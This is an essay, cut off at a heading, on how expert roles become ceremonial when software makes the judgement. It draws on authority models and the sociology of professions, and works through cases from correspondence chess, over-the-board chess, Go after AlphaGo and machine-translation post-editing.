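# Loss of purpose and status when expert professions become ceremonial under AI

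## What it means for an expert role to become ceremonial

An expert role becomes ceremonial when the person who holds it keeps the title, the licence and the signature, but someone or something else makes the decisions they sign off on. This is now a practical question in translation, radiology, software engineering and several other professions, because software produces much of the judgement that people used to seek from a trained person. The condition is older than the software, however. Some German employers demand a sick note from the first day of absence, so a worker with a cold has to see a doctor even when neither of them thinks the visit is medically necessary. *What primary care physicians in Germany consider meaningful and meaningless work* (2026) quotes one general practitioner who called this "rather pointless". The examination presumably seldom changes what happens next, but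 the employer still wants the doctor's signature.

An expert role is ceremonial when its holder keeps the title and formal sign-off but their judgement rarely changes the outcome. This is a matter of degree, so someone has to count how often experts' judgement changes outcomes before calling their profession ceremonial.

An expert whose role becomes ceremonial still has a job, sometimes because a rule requires it, and may still be well paid for signing off. It is harder to distinguish a ceremonial role from the ordinary use of tools. A doctor who reads a thermometer relies on it for a number but still decides what to do about the fever, and so gives up no authority. The role starts to become ceremonial when the tool's output is itself the decision, such as whether to treat a patient, and all that is left for the doctor to do is agree.

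Even then, the loss isn't automatic. *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy*, a 2025 scoping review, found five studies that reported worries about AI reducing doctors' control over clinical decisions. Four reported that AI might strengthen that control, particularly for less experienced doctors, who could gain certainty or new ideas from it. Three studies reported both. Most of these findings are about possible effects, so they provide little evidence of how AI has affected doctors so far.

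Autonomy also has several parts. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (2026) builds on a model with seven, including the choice of which patients to accept, control over diagnosis and treatment, and control over how others evaluate the care. A doctor could lose most control over diagnosis and treatment to software and keep full control over which patients to accept. So it is usually safer to call a particular task ceremonial than to call the whole job ceremonial.

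### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In its corporate examples, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions send up. Different people can hold the two kinds of authority when one is better informed than the other. A superior can always reverse a subordinate, but a superior who knows much less about the matter does better to approve, so long as the two don't want very different things.

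The model has a principal (the superior) and an agent (the subordinate), who face several possible projects that look identical at the start. At least one of them is bad enough that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. Each party spends effort on finding out. With probability E the principal learns what every project is worth, and with probability e the agent does. A principal who has learned this picks the project she prefers. If only the agent has learned it, the agent proposes a favourite and the principal approves. If neither has, nothing happens. The agent therefore effectively decides with probability

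(1 − E)e

This product, which Aghion and Tirole do not name, is the weight on the agent's preferred project in their payoff equations.

Suppose the principal is a professional who forms an independent view in 60% of cases (E = 0.6), and the agent is software that has a usable recommendation in 70% (e = 0.7). The professional decides 60% of cases, the software effectively decides 28% (0.4 × 0.7), and nobody has an answer in the remaining 12%. If the caseload then grows and the software improves, so that E falls to 0.1 and e rises to 0.95, the software's share rises to 85.5% (0.9 × 0.95), even though the professional's formal right to decide has not changed.

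Why would E fall? Part of the answer is overload, which makes each additional bit of knowledge costlier to acquire. The other part comes from the condition that fixes how much the principal bothers to learn:

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

Here B is the value to the principal of her own best project, α is the fraction of B she can expect if the agent's preferred project goes ahead (Aghion and Tirole call this congruence), and g′(E) is the marginal cost of checking. The left side is the return to checking. With α at 0.8 and e at 0.7, the return is 0.44B. With both at 0.95, it is less than 0.10B, so the incentive to check falls by more than three quarters without anyone being lazy.

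It also matters when the expert gets involved. Aghion and Tirole observe in a footnote that outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only after the thesis is finished usually have to accept it. Anyone who first sees a case after the machine has completed its answer is in much the same position.

The model is also a reason for caution about the override rate, the share of cases in which the human departs from the machine's recommendation. In its simplest version only two projects matter, and α is the chance that both parties prefer the same one. An override then requires that the professional has an independent view, that the machine makes a recommendation, and that the two disagree. The probability of all three is Ee(1 − α). The figures below are illustrative.

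| Situation | E | e | α | Software effectively decides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried reviewer, middling software | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 28% | 8.4% |
| Overloaded reviewer, good software | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 85.5% | 0.5% |
| Attentive reviewer, excellent software | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9.5% | 0.9% |

In a log of approvals the last two reviewers would be hard to tell apart. Yet one of them has a view of nine cases in ten and the other of one in ten. By Aghion and Tirole's measure the attentive reviewer still holds real authority, while by the definition given earlier the post is close to ceremonial all the same, since this reviewer's judgement hardly ever changes anything. Both descriptions are right, and they matter for different reasons. Whether anyone would notice a new kind of machine error depends on E. Whether the reviewer goes home feeling that the day's work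 made a difference may depend more on the last column. (The incentive to stay attentive is also weakest in the third row, at about 0.06B, so such a reviewer is relying on something other than the model's motives.)

The analogy is weak in a few places. Software has no private benefit in the model's sense, which covers perks, skills acquired on the job, the chance to show ability, and the trouble of carrying out a project. Those benefits motivate human agents, who stop trying if the principal keeps overruling them, so the principal has a reason to interfere less. Software doesn't perform worse because someone checks it, so that reason disappears, along with half of the paper's central trade-off. The firms that sell and buy the software do have interests, though, and can build them into its recommendations.

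An agent in the model who has learned nothing prefers to admit it, which is a large part of why the principal can safely approve proposals blindly. Software often returns an answer regardless. The principal in the model also hires the agent and writes the contract, whereas an employed professional may choose neither the software nor the number of cases to get through in a day, so E is partly the employer's decision. Despite these differences, the model's point that the right to overrule is worth little to someone with no independent view of the case still applies.

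### How professions hold their work

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a contract allocates the right to decide. Sociologists have focused more on how an occupation acquires such a right. Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) uses the word "jurisdiction" for a profession's recognised claim to a kind of work. Professions press these claims in law, in public opinion and in the workplace, and the three claims can diverge. For example, a statute may reserve a task for one group long after another group has started doing it. A ceremonial role is an extreme case, in which a profession keeps its legal claim to the work after losing its claim in the workplace.

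Eliot Freidson, the sociologist of medicine, held that an occupation is a profession only if it controls the substance of its own work. *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited* (Wolinsky, 1988) explains that, on this view, formal institutions protect that control from outsiders. Cab drivers and lighthouse keepers are also left alone, but only because no one cares to intervene. Society grants a profession autonomy by law once the public believes that the occupation is skilled and serves others, whether or not that belief is true. If Freidson is right, a profession that keeps its licence but loses control over the substance of its work has lost what the licence was for.

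Marie Haug raised a similar possibility in 1973, when she proposed "deprofessionalization" as a hypothesis against the then popular idea that every occupation was turning into a profession. Haug (1988) returned to it in *A Re-examination of the Hypothesis of Physician Deprofessionalization*, which examined medicine's monopoly of knowledge, doctors' autonomy at work, and their authority over patients. She named computers as the greatest threat to the monopoly. Any knowledge that people could codify, including the results of experience, could be stored in a computer's memory, so she suggested that the issue might one day be who knows how to retrieve it. She concluded that the evidence favoured the hypothesis but was not enough to retain it with 95% confidence, and she proposed another look in about 2009.

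Freidson replied, as Wolinsky quotes him, that new knowledge keeps replacing whatever reaches the public, and that the members of each profession decide what the computers store and are the ones equipped to interpret it. He added that dominance belongs to the profession as a whole, so a rank-and-file doctor may take orders from other doctors without medicine losing its dominance. This was a good answer for its time, and Hafferty (1988), in *Theories at the Crossroads*, judged that case studies of physicians across countries tended to support Freidson.

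The part about storage looks weak for present software, because a system that learns from examples doesn't need a committee of specialists to write down its rules, even if specialists supplied the examples. The part about the profession as a body looks stronger, and it gives a reason to watch for a small group of experts who set the protocols and test the systems while the majority sign. A profession could then keep its real authority even though most of its members had a ceremonial role.

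*Transformative Impact of the Internet on the Boundaries for the Physician Profession* (2025) describes the extreme case. Professionals exist because they can make better assessments than laypeople. If they couldn't, according to the article, people would need to consult a doctor only to get a prescription, and professional authority would break down. Doctors would still have the legal power to prescribe, but their judgement would be no better than a layperson's.

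Charles Derber, writing in the early 1980s about professionals who had become employees, distinguished losing control over means (how to do the work) from losing control over ends (what the work is for). Rosen (1999), in *"Proletarianizing" Lives*, cites his definition of the second as losing "control over policy and value objectives". Derber's professionals had mostly lost control over ends, since management set the goals but left them a fair amount of discretion over method. Software that makes the expert judgement threatens to reverse this by taking away control over means first. A doctor may still settle with the patient what the treatment should achieve, and a translator may still settle with the client whom the text is for. Derber's cases don't show whether keeping control over ends is much of a consolation for losing control over means.

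Rosen doubts that control is the only factor, because professionals have always sold their labour and have never worked just as they pleased. He compares two junior lawyers, one at a large corporate firm and one at a mass-market seller of legal services. Both work long hours, fill in blanks in documents that others drafted, and need approval for what they produce. But the first can hope for a partnership, and with it a different relation to the work, while the second can at best be promoted into management. Work that involves little judgement is bearable, and quite normal, as a stage on the way to exercising some, but a ceremonial role may have no later stage.

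Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, offer an explanation for why anyone would go on paying for a signature that changes nothing. They argue that organisations keep many of their structures because the law, public opinion and the courts' ideas of negligence require them, regardless of what the structures contribute to output. Professions are among their main examples. Society expects organisations, and the law often obliges them, to give certain work to the proper occupation, "over and above any calculations of its efficiency". In an example similar to the German sick note, a sick worker must be treated by a doctor who follows accepted procedures, and whether the treatment works is less important.

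Such organisations get by through what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. The formal structure stays in place while daily work departs from it, and people inside and outside assume that everyone is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan don't regard this as fraud, and they take no position on whether the arrangement does good overall. The assumption of good faith may even lead people to do their best in an awkward arrangement. They argue, however, that these organisations keep inspection to a minimum because it would expose the gap, and that accrediting bodies and government agencies tend to accept this. If they are right, figures on how often a sign-off changes anything will be scarcest where sign-off has become most ceremonial.

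They also expected ceremony to be more common where output is hard to judge, as in schools and government bureaucracies, and efficiency to matter more where customers can easily judge what they get. By that reasoning, a signature requirement that is no longer useful should last longer in a hospital than in a business whose customers can test the product themselves.

### Purpose, esteem and pay

What does the holder of such a role lose? The most useful account of what makes work motivating is still that of Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*. They describe a job by five characteristics. Skill variety is the range of abilities it calls on. Task identity is the degree to which a worker completes a whole piece of work with a visible result, and task significance is the work's effect on other people's lives. These three feed the sense that the work is meaningful.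 Autonomy, meaning discretion over scheduling and procedure, feeds a separate feeling of personal responsibility for the results, and feedback tells workers how well they are doing. The characteristics combine into a single score:

motivating potential = (variety + identity + significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

A job's score is the average of its variety, identity and significance, multiplied by autonomy and by feedback, so a job with almost no autonomy scores close to zero however important it is. In an invented example, an expert's job that rates 6 out of 7 on variety, identity, significance and autonomy and 5 on feedback scores 6 × 6 × 5 = 180. If software takes over the judgement, significance stays at 6 because the patients are as ill as ever, but variety and identity might drop to 3 and autonomy to 2. The score is then 4 × 2 × 5 = 40. Purpose involves believing both that the work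 matters and that one's own contribution makes a difference to it, and the expert now has only the first belief.

Hackman and Oldham tested their model on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven business organisations, and the results broadly supported it. Autonomy correlated at 0.51 with satisfaction about personal growth and at 0.38 with general satisfaction, but only at 0.19 with managers' ratings of how effective the person's work was. The two satisfaction figures may be higher partly because both measures came from the same people's answers to the same questionnaire. The results gave less support to the idea that autonomy works by making people feel responsible. Autonomy predicted both kinds of satisfaction better than felt responsibility did, which suggests that people value discretion for other reasons as well. The study did not include people who had just lost autonomy to a machine. Hackman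 and Oldham also expected people with a strong need for growth to respond most to a rich job. It is plausible that experts tend to be such people, though the study doesn't show it, and if so they would have more to lose when their role becomes ceremonial.

Occupational status is the esteem that other people attach to an occupation, and it is distinct from both purpose and pay. American medicine shows how far esteem and income can diverge. Average physician income rose from $41,800 in 1970 to $119,500 in 1986, and Wolinsky points out that it rose even after inflation, while critics were saying that doctors were losing their autonomy. He took this as evidence against those critics who claimed that doctors were sinking into the proletariat. The rise is also consistent with authority declining for a long time before salaries reflect it. Over the same period, Haug found that patients, especially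 younger and better educated ones, were less willing to take a doctor's word on trust. Freidson denied that medicine had lost any prestige relative to other occupations, a dispute that income figures could not have settled.

### Four questions for every case

1. Who holds the formal right to decide? It may rest on a statute, a licence, a contract or the rules of a competition, and in some occupations no rule ever reserved the work for anyone.

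2. How often does the human change the outcome? Where someone has counted, the override rate answers this. It needs reading together with how much time and independent information the person had, for the reason that the two reviewers with rates below 1% make plain.

3. Do the changes improve the outcome? A reviewer can catch a machine's mistake or spoil a correct answer, and only the difference between the two counts as a benefit. A role that changes one case in a thousand may still be worth keeping if that case would have killed someone.

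4. What happened to pay, to the number of people in the occupation, and to its esteem? Each needs its own evidence, because one can rise while another falls.

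## Chess and Go: players after the machine became stronger

Board games make it fairly easy to check whether human judgement still changes outcomes, because every game has a public result. Chess players have lived with stronger machines for longer than most other experts. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and *How Computers Made Humans Better at Chess* (Morris, 2016) describes how human chess then became more popular, which few people had expected. In 2016 a program beat one of the best players of Go, the East Asian game of surrounding territory. Nobody can now beat the best programs at either game on even terms.

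Three groups of players have had to adapt, under different rules, to machines stronger than they are. Correspondence chess players, who take days over a move and send it through a server, may consult chess programs ("engines") as much as they like. Over-the-board players, who sit across from each other, may prepare with engines but not use them during a game. Go professionals compete under a similar ban and now learn much of their game from AI.

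### Correspondence chess, where engines are legal

A world championship final of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) normally has 17 players, each playing the other 16 at the same time, for a total of 136 games. Leonardo Ljubičić, the 28th champion, said in an interview for *Better than an engine* (Fischer, 2016) that nobody could achieve anything significant without engines, but that a player still chose the opening and steered the analysis.

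Steering matters because an engine can't examine every continuation. It discards most of them early to search the rest more deeply, and it sometimes discards a good one. The player can ask for the next-best move, step into the line the engine dropped, and restart the analysis from there. Ljubičić had an over-the-board rating of about 2200 and was choosing between the suggestions of programs rated above 3300, which he thought was a bad situation. He stayed with one or two engines for years and learned where they went wrong.

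Jon Edwards, who later won the 32nd championship, gives an example in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023). In 2017 he played Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12 Edwards made a bishop move that seemed to lose a knight three moves later, and even after days of analysis engines still scored it as a loss. But once Black has trapped the knight, White can sacrifice the bishop and win by force. The engines confirmed this only when Edwards started them from the sacrifice. He knew to look there because he had written a book about that type of sacrifice. Viswanathan Anand, a former over-the-board world champion, reached the same position soon afterwards and played a different move.

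Such games show that one player could add more to an engine's play than another, and that a player who always took the engine's first choice would have missed the win. They don't quite prove that a human with an engine beats an engine alone, since Lobanov had an engine too.

Edwards's *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) dates the end of this period to about 2021. Older engines mostly relied on brute-force search, so a human plan could beat them if it paid off further ahead than they could calculate. Newer engines use neural networks trained to judge a position without calculating that far. Edwards thought the main hope left was very slow manoeuvring behind a fixed pawn structure. He tried this in the final against Sergey Osipov, with a four-step plan to induce Black to push one pawn down the board. After 37 moves the pawn had gone part of the way. The next step would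 have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50, so Edwards tried something else and drew on move 119.

In his magazine article of the same year, Edwards insisted that computers were "nowhere near powerful enough to make the moves". Both accounts may be right, because a player can continue to choose the moves well when doing so no longer wins games.

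The crosstable in ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final* and the champions' own accounts show that the winner's margin had long been shrinking.

| Final | Winner | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5th (1960s) | Hans Berliner | +12 |
| 28th (began 2013) | Leonardo Ljubičić | +4 |
| 29th | Aleksandr Dronov | +3 |
| 32nd (began 2020) | Jon Edwards | +2 |
| 33rd (began 2022) | ten players | +1 |

Even the +2 makes Edwards's result look stronger than it was. In the 32nd final, 119 of the 136 games were drawn, and 13 of the 17 wins came against the player who finished last. One of Edwards's two wins came from a clerical error. He tied with three others and took the title on a tie-break score of 68.25 to 68.

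The 33rd final ran from 20 November 2022 to 11 August 2025. According to Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 126 games were drawn, and the only 10 wins resulted from the sudden death of one competitor, Dronov, who had won the 29th final. The ten players who gained those wins, in effect because their games against Dronov were still running, drew all their other games and share the title. Dronov's other six opponents must have drawn with him, presumably before he died, and they finished half a point behind.

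The next final started in December 2024 with 15 players, because the federation could not find 17 qualified players willing to take part. Tani (2026) wrote in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54% of the games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!"

Chess seems to be a draw when neither side makes a mistake, and The Spectator Australia points out that stronger play brings more draws among both humans and engines. One player may understand a position far better than the other and still be unable to win it, so the draws don't prove that humans contribute nothing to the moves. But they do mean that the human contribution hardly ever changes the result, and by that test top correspondence chess is ceremonial. The player is much like the attentive reviewer with excellent software in the earlier example. A person can still make the result worse, as with the clerical error.

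The federation and its members have tried to bring back decisive games. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) announced a tournament of 13 players and 78 games to test a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. A win counts 5–0, and a draw counts 3–1 if one side finishes with more material and 2–2 if neither does. One reader objected that extra material doesn't always mean a better position, and that players would stop making sacrifices. Another asked why the federation didn't ban engines, but acknowledged that only statistical programs could catch anyone who broke the ban.

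The ICCF has also introduced an optional new tie-break, but it only ranks the players and doesn't change the games. A more direct remedy for draws is to use unbalanced openings, where players must start from a position that already favours one side, as in engine matches. In the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Jouni, 2025), one entrant was pleased to be in a tournament where "99% of the games will not be draws". Shuffling the pieces on the back row, as in Chess960, may not be enough. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) reports that a final of seven players took almost four years and still needed an extra tie-break, which favoured the player with the lower rating.

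Edwards calls correspondence chess a canary in the coal mine. He expects accountants, doctors, lawyers and others to find their professions under stress within a decade because, like correspondence chess players, they have large databases, strong software, and hardware cheap enough to put both within everyone's reach. He also ran his cherished old games through modern engines and found serious errors in almost all of them. Other experts may well have the same experience with their own past work.

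Correspondence chess differs from medicine, however, because its players compete against each other. It lost its point as a contest because both sides got the same excellent help, so neither gained an advantage. If software made every diagnosis correct, doctors might feel as Edwards does, but patients would be delighted. Correspondence chess is therefore some evidence of how experts experience the change, but much weaker evidence of whether anyone should want to prevent it.

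The players have not left either. Tani (2026) reports 221 entrants in the preliminary round of the world championship, up from 180 the year before, although entries to the tournaments where players earn titles fell by about 8% in 2025. Frerichs (2026), in *Report of the Qualifications Commissioner to the ICCF Congress 2026, Neuhardenberg*, counted 841 new titles in 14 months, against 462 in the previous 12. New senior international masters rose from 21 to 119. The federation had recently introduced a new rating system, which may explain part of the increase. It is awarding more titles while game results distinguish less clearly between stronger and weaker players.

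### Over-the-board chess, where engines are banned

The gap between human and machine is just as wide at the board. TechSpot puts the engine Stockfish at a rating of about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best player ever. Under the standard rating formula, a player who is D points weaker can expect to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game. With D at 800 this is 1/101, or about one point in a hundred games. (Engines and people rarely play each other, so the two scales may not match exactly.)

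Players still decide the games because the rules ban engine help during play. Without it, people make mistakes that let their opponents win. Ratings, titles and prizes depend on results against other people, so engines being stronger doesn't affect the ranking.

Engines have taken over much of the preparation. Masters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines they have checked by computer. The New Atlantis quotes Judit Polgár, once the youngest grandmaster in history, who recalled that by the early 2000s anyone who didn't use an engine was falling behind. Engines also showed that many openings people had thought playable were bad, which left fewer positions in which both sides believed they had a chance. The low point may have been the 2018 world championship match, when Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all 12 slow games. Carlsen later stopped defending the title, citing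 a lack of motivation, and focused on faster chess and a form with random starting positions, where memorised lines are of little use.

Younger players began choosing moves that engines rate lower but that people find hard to answer. Engine evaluations are based on perfect replies, so they don't measure how hard a position is for a person. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title, the 18-year-old Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu played a move that engines had long rated as inferior. His opponent had to think without preparation, and lost. Jan Gustafsson, a grandmaster and trainer, warns against preparing by just playing through the engine's top moves, which he calls "hitting spacebar" after the key that plays them. Players who prepare this way look strong until an opponent departs from the moves they studied.

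Over-the-board chess is less purely human than its rules suggest, as correspondence players have noticed. In the comments under Fischer's interview, a reader accused correspondence players of taking credit for their engines' work. One of them replied that every serious new opening idea in over-the-board chess in the previous five years had relied heavily on engines, and asked why that was respectable while using engines in correspondence chess was cheating. The question is fair, and part of the answer is that an over-the-board player must still find most of the moves alone, under time pressure and in front of spectators.

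That answer depends on people believing the ban works. As early as 2016, the reader who had accused the correspondence players compared the check-in at international tournaments to airport security. Organisers can search players at a hall but not a correspondence player who spends weeks on a move at home, which is a practical reason the two forms of chess ended up with opposite rules.

Kasparov has said that AI hasn't hurt chess and that people remain interested in human players, according to The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI*. The scattered figures on participation and money are consistent with his view. ChessBase's *World Seniors* reports a record 467 players from 67 countries at the 2025 championships for players over 50 and over 65. The international federation, FIDE (2025), noted larger prize funds at several of its events and the creation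 of some new ones. Neither source shows what chess would have been like without engines, but these figures are not what we would expect from a collapsing profession.

### Go after AlphaGo

Lee Sedol of South Korea was among the strongest Go players in the world when he played DeepMind's program AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016. AlphaGo won 4–1 (*AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*), and the following year it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0. Lee retired in 2019. *Former Go champion beaten by DeepMind retires after declaring AI invincible* (techyes, 2019) quotes his explanation that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated".

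Lee had lost a belief about what being the best meant, although the rules of Go had not changed and he could have gone on playing humans for prize money, as his colleagues did, without facing a machine in title matches. The Decoder reports that in 2024 he told the New York Times that losing had felt like the collapse of his "entire world". He had also seen Go as an art. towforce (2026), in *Article*, quotes him as saying in early 2026 that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art."

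His other recent statements are warmer. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, wrote that Go became even more popular in Korea after the match. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* reports that in March 2026 he spoke of a new era of collaboration and suggested that AI could make Go easier to learn. In April, by then a professor at a technical university, he appeared with DeepMind's chief executive at an anniversary event. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* (2026), he said there that everything had changed after AlphaGo and that he had realised how narrow his perspective had been. These statements may not show a simple recovery, because Lee wrote the 2024 piece for Google, which owns DeepMind, and the March and April appearances were at AI companies' events. Jo (2026), in *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps*, reports that in July 2026 he told an audience of Korean executives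 that conviction, philosophy and narrative belong only to humans, and also that AI will widen social gaps.

The work changed a great deal for those who stayed. Fanatical Futurist (2026), reposting an article from MIT Technology Review, describes professionals who train to reproduce the AI's moves as closely as they can, often without understanding them, because they could not compete otherwise. Shin Jin-seo, the world number one, makes the same move as the AI 37.5% of the time. He plays from memory and judgement, with no AI recommendation to accept or reject, so this figure measures how much he has absorbed and is not an override rate in the earlier sense.

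Shin, Kim and van Opheusden (2023) found that human players' decisions may have improved after superhuman AI arrived, and that the improvement went along with more moves that nobody had played before. However, an average over whole games can rise just because players have memorised stronger openings, so a better average doesn't show that they think better in unfamiliar positions.

In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied almost 70,000 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021, comparing play before and after February 2017, when the first strong AI program became publicly available. They examined the standard corner patterns that players have refined over centuries, defined as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. The pattern that became the most popular had almost never appeared before, and it soon made up 18.7% of the total. The combined share of the four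 most common patterns had been 8–13% for some 15 years, but rose to as much as 37% after 2017.

Choi and colleagues also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the patterns' squared shares. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, as if professionals had gone from using 200 equally common patterns to using 20. The study has no comparison group, but the change came so suddenly after a long stable period that it is hard to think of a cause other than AI.

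The two studies measure different things, so novelty can rise while variety falls. A move is novel if nobody has played it before, but variety falls if everybody then plays it. Both seem to have happened in professional Go, where the machine introduced many new ideas and players quickly agreed on which to copy.

The strongest players copied the program most. By 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of those used by the best tenth of players and 52.6% of those used by the weakest tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that only very strong players can work out how to follow up the program's moves, because it gives no reasons for them, and that these players had nobody else left to learn from. They also found that players now spend less time on the opening and more on the later stages, where they can no longer rely on preparation and must make their own decisions.

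Professional Go still attracts money and attention. In June 2026, Wang Xinghao of China won the LG Cup, a major international title, and received 300 million won, roughly US$200,000 (Star News Korea, 2026). By 2023, Shin Jin-seo had earned more than a billion won in prizes in each of four consecutive years (The Asia Business Daily, *Shin Jin-seo Wins Ing Cup at Go Olympics*, 2023).

In July 2026 Shin played three games against KataGo, a free program that many professionals study with. Humans can no longer meet such programs on even terms, so he started with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026). The organisers also gave Shin five hours per game but limited KataGo to 20 seconds per move and barred it from calculating during his turns (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). Shin lost the first game and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points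 (권, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, 2026). His prize was 250 million won and a car (信報財經新聞, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026).

Frank Lantz asked the Go teacher Nate Morse how impressive Shin's handicap result against KataGo was. Morse said that professionals with the same handicap lose about 90% of their casual games against FineArt, another strong program, and almost never win by more than a few points, though he suspected that KataGo's settings had made it less aggressive than it could have been. In the second game, Shin steered into a huge, complicated opening sequence, which fills up the board and leaves less room to lose the lead. He could play it safely because he had memorised the correct moves, which he had learned from KataGo.

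The sponsors were wealthy fans who hope to repeat the match every year. Everyone involved knew the machine was stronger, and the sponsors paid to see how close a person could come to matching it.

### Work valued as a performance and work valued for its result

Go fans could already get better Go than Shin's for free on their own computers, but they wanted to watch him play. When people value work as a human performance, a better machine is no substitute, because they care partly that a person did it. They have no such reason to prefer a person if they value the work for its result. Correspondence chess used to attract players partly because, with days to think, they could produce the best chess there was. Engines now produce better chess, and the correspondence game has never had much of an audience to sustain it. The ICCF lists one recent tournament with a total prize fund of 6,000 euros,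 of which the winner gets 900. Wang's prize for the LG Cup was roughly two hundred times that winner's share.

Both kinds of chess use the same pieces and much the same rules, so the distinction depends on what other people want from the activity and on whether someone can keep the machine out. Spectators place little value on a performance that might secretly be a machine's, so a ban on machines protects human players only while it is credible. It also protects few people, since tournament prizes go mainly to the players whom others most want to watch. Most experts in other fields have no spectators, only people who want a result, such as a patient who wants to know where a wrist is fractured.

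Keeping the audience also doesn't guarantee keeping a sense of purpose. Lee had the audience, the income and full control over his own moves, and he still gave up. Meanwhile, hundreds of people enter correspondence events for little money, even though they can expect to draw nearly every game. Some of them presumably enjoy the analysis for its own sake. Their participation shows that purpose can survive after the contest has become a formality. Philosophers who write about achievement have tried to explain what these players still have and what Lee lost.

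## Translation: from writing the text to correcting it

People usually value a translation for its result, so translators, unlike Go professionals, had little protection when software became good enough for many ordinary texts. Many now spend part of their week post-editing, or correcting a machine's translation instead of translating from the source.

Many translators are freelancers who work through agencies. The agency takes the client's order, finds a translator, proposes the terms and keeps part of the fee. So when a translator's job gets worse, it can be hard to tell whether the software or the agency caused it.

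### Four ways of working

Translators who work from the source often start by reading it through. Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 19 professionals for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026), and seven said they do this to get a sense of a text's technical terms, idioms and tone. One also researched the author. When a sentence can't keep everything, the translator then decides what to give up. In a legal document, for example, they might give up tone to keep the exact meaning.

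A translation memory is a database of earlier sentences paired with their translations. When a new sentence resembles a stored one, the program offers the old translation, and the translator accepts, adapts or ignores it. The suggested wording normally comes from another translator or from the same translator's earlier work.

Post-editing spread after 2016, when Google moved its translation service to neural networks. In post-editing, software drafts every sentence, and the translator compares the draft with the source and corrects it. The translator no longer makes the first decision about how to word a sentence. In a 2024 survey of 50 full-time translators in the United States, several described this first decision as the part of the job they expected to lose.

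Software can also score each machine-translated sentence for likely quality. Sentences that score above a threshold go straight to the client or appear locked in the translator's file, and the translator checks the rest. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 sentences pass, and one in a hundred of those contains a serious mistake. Eighty sentences with serious mistakes then reach the reader, and the translator can't catch them, however careful she is, because she was asked to check only the other 2,000.

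For freelancers who work through agencies, control over the work typically looks like this:

| Way of working | Who chooses the wording | Who sets the pace | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the source | The translator | The translator, within a deadline | Agency and translator, for the whole text |
| With stored translations | The translator, starting from old sentences where they match | The translator, within a deadline that may allow for repeats | The agency, which may pay less or nothing for repeats |
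| Post-editing | The software first, then the translator | The agency, which expects more words a day | The agency, usually at a lower rate per word |
| Checking scored text | The software, except in sentences a person sees | The agency or client, partly through the threshold | The agency or client, who may pay only for the sentences checked |

The translator has less control over wording in each successive row. Translators may have had little control over pace and price from the start, especially freelancers who depended on one or two agencies.

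### How much of the work has changed

*The status of post-editing in the language industry* cites the annual European Language Industry Survey, in which the share of professional translation businesses using machine translation rose from over 30% in 2023 to 40% in 2024 and more than 50% in 2025. ATC (2026), the association of UK agencies, reports that almost every agency now uses AI in some way.

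According to an industry report in Southern Metropolis Daily, *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (2026), companies in China now deliver nearly 30% of translation jobs with software alone and about 40% through post-editing.

Most post-editing isn't ceremonial, because the translator corrects whatever is wrong or clumsy in the draft. It would become ceremonial if drafts needed almost no correction. But clients would then have little reason to keep paying a translator, and many seem to stop, since 30% of Chinese jobs involve no human. A ceremonial sign-off could still last where custom demands one, as it may in publishing. Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, said at a book fair that no reputable publisher would print an unedited machine translation.

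Translators differ widely in how much post-editing they do. Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues (2025), in *Translators’ Work-Related Quality of Life*, analysed answers from 381 members of the UK's Institute of Translation and Interpreting, collected in August and September 2024. Post-editing made up 23.5% of their work on average, but a third did none, and for 18% it was more than half of their work. These members averaged about 20 years of experience, so they may find it easier than beginners to turn down post-editing.

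For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed members of Quebec's professional association at the end of 2025. More respondents agreed than disagreed that their work had shifted from translating towards post-editing. The paper also cites a 2022 French survey in which 57% of translators refused post-editing altogether, because they found it dull or badly paid.

### Pay, control and the use of skills

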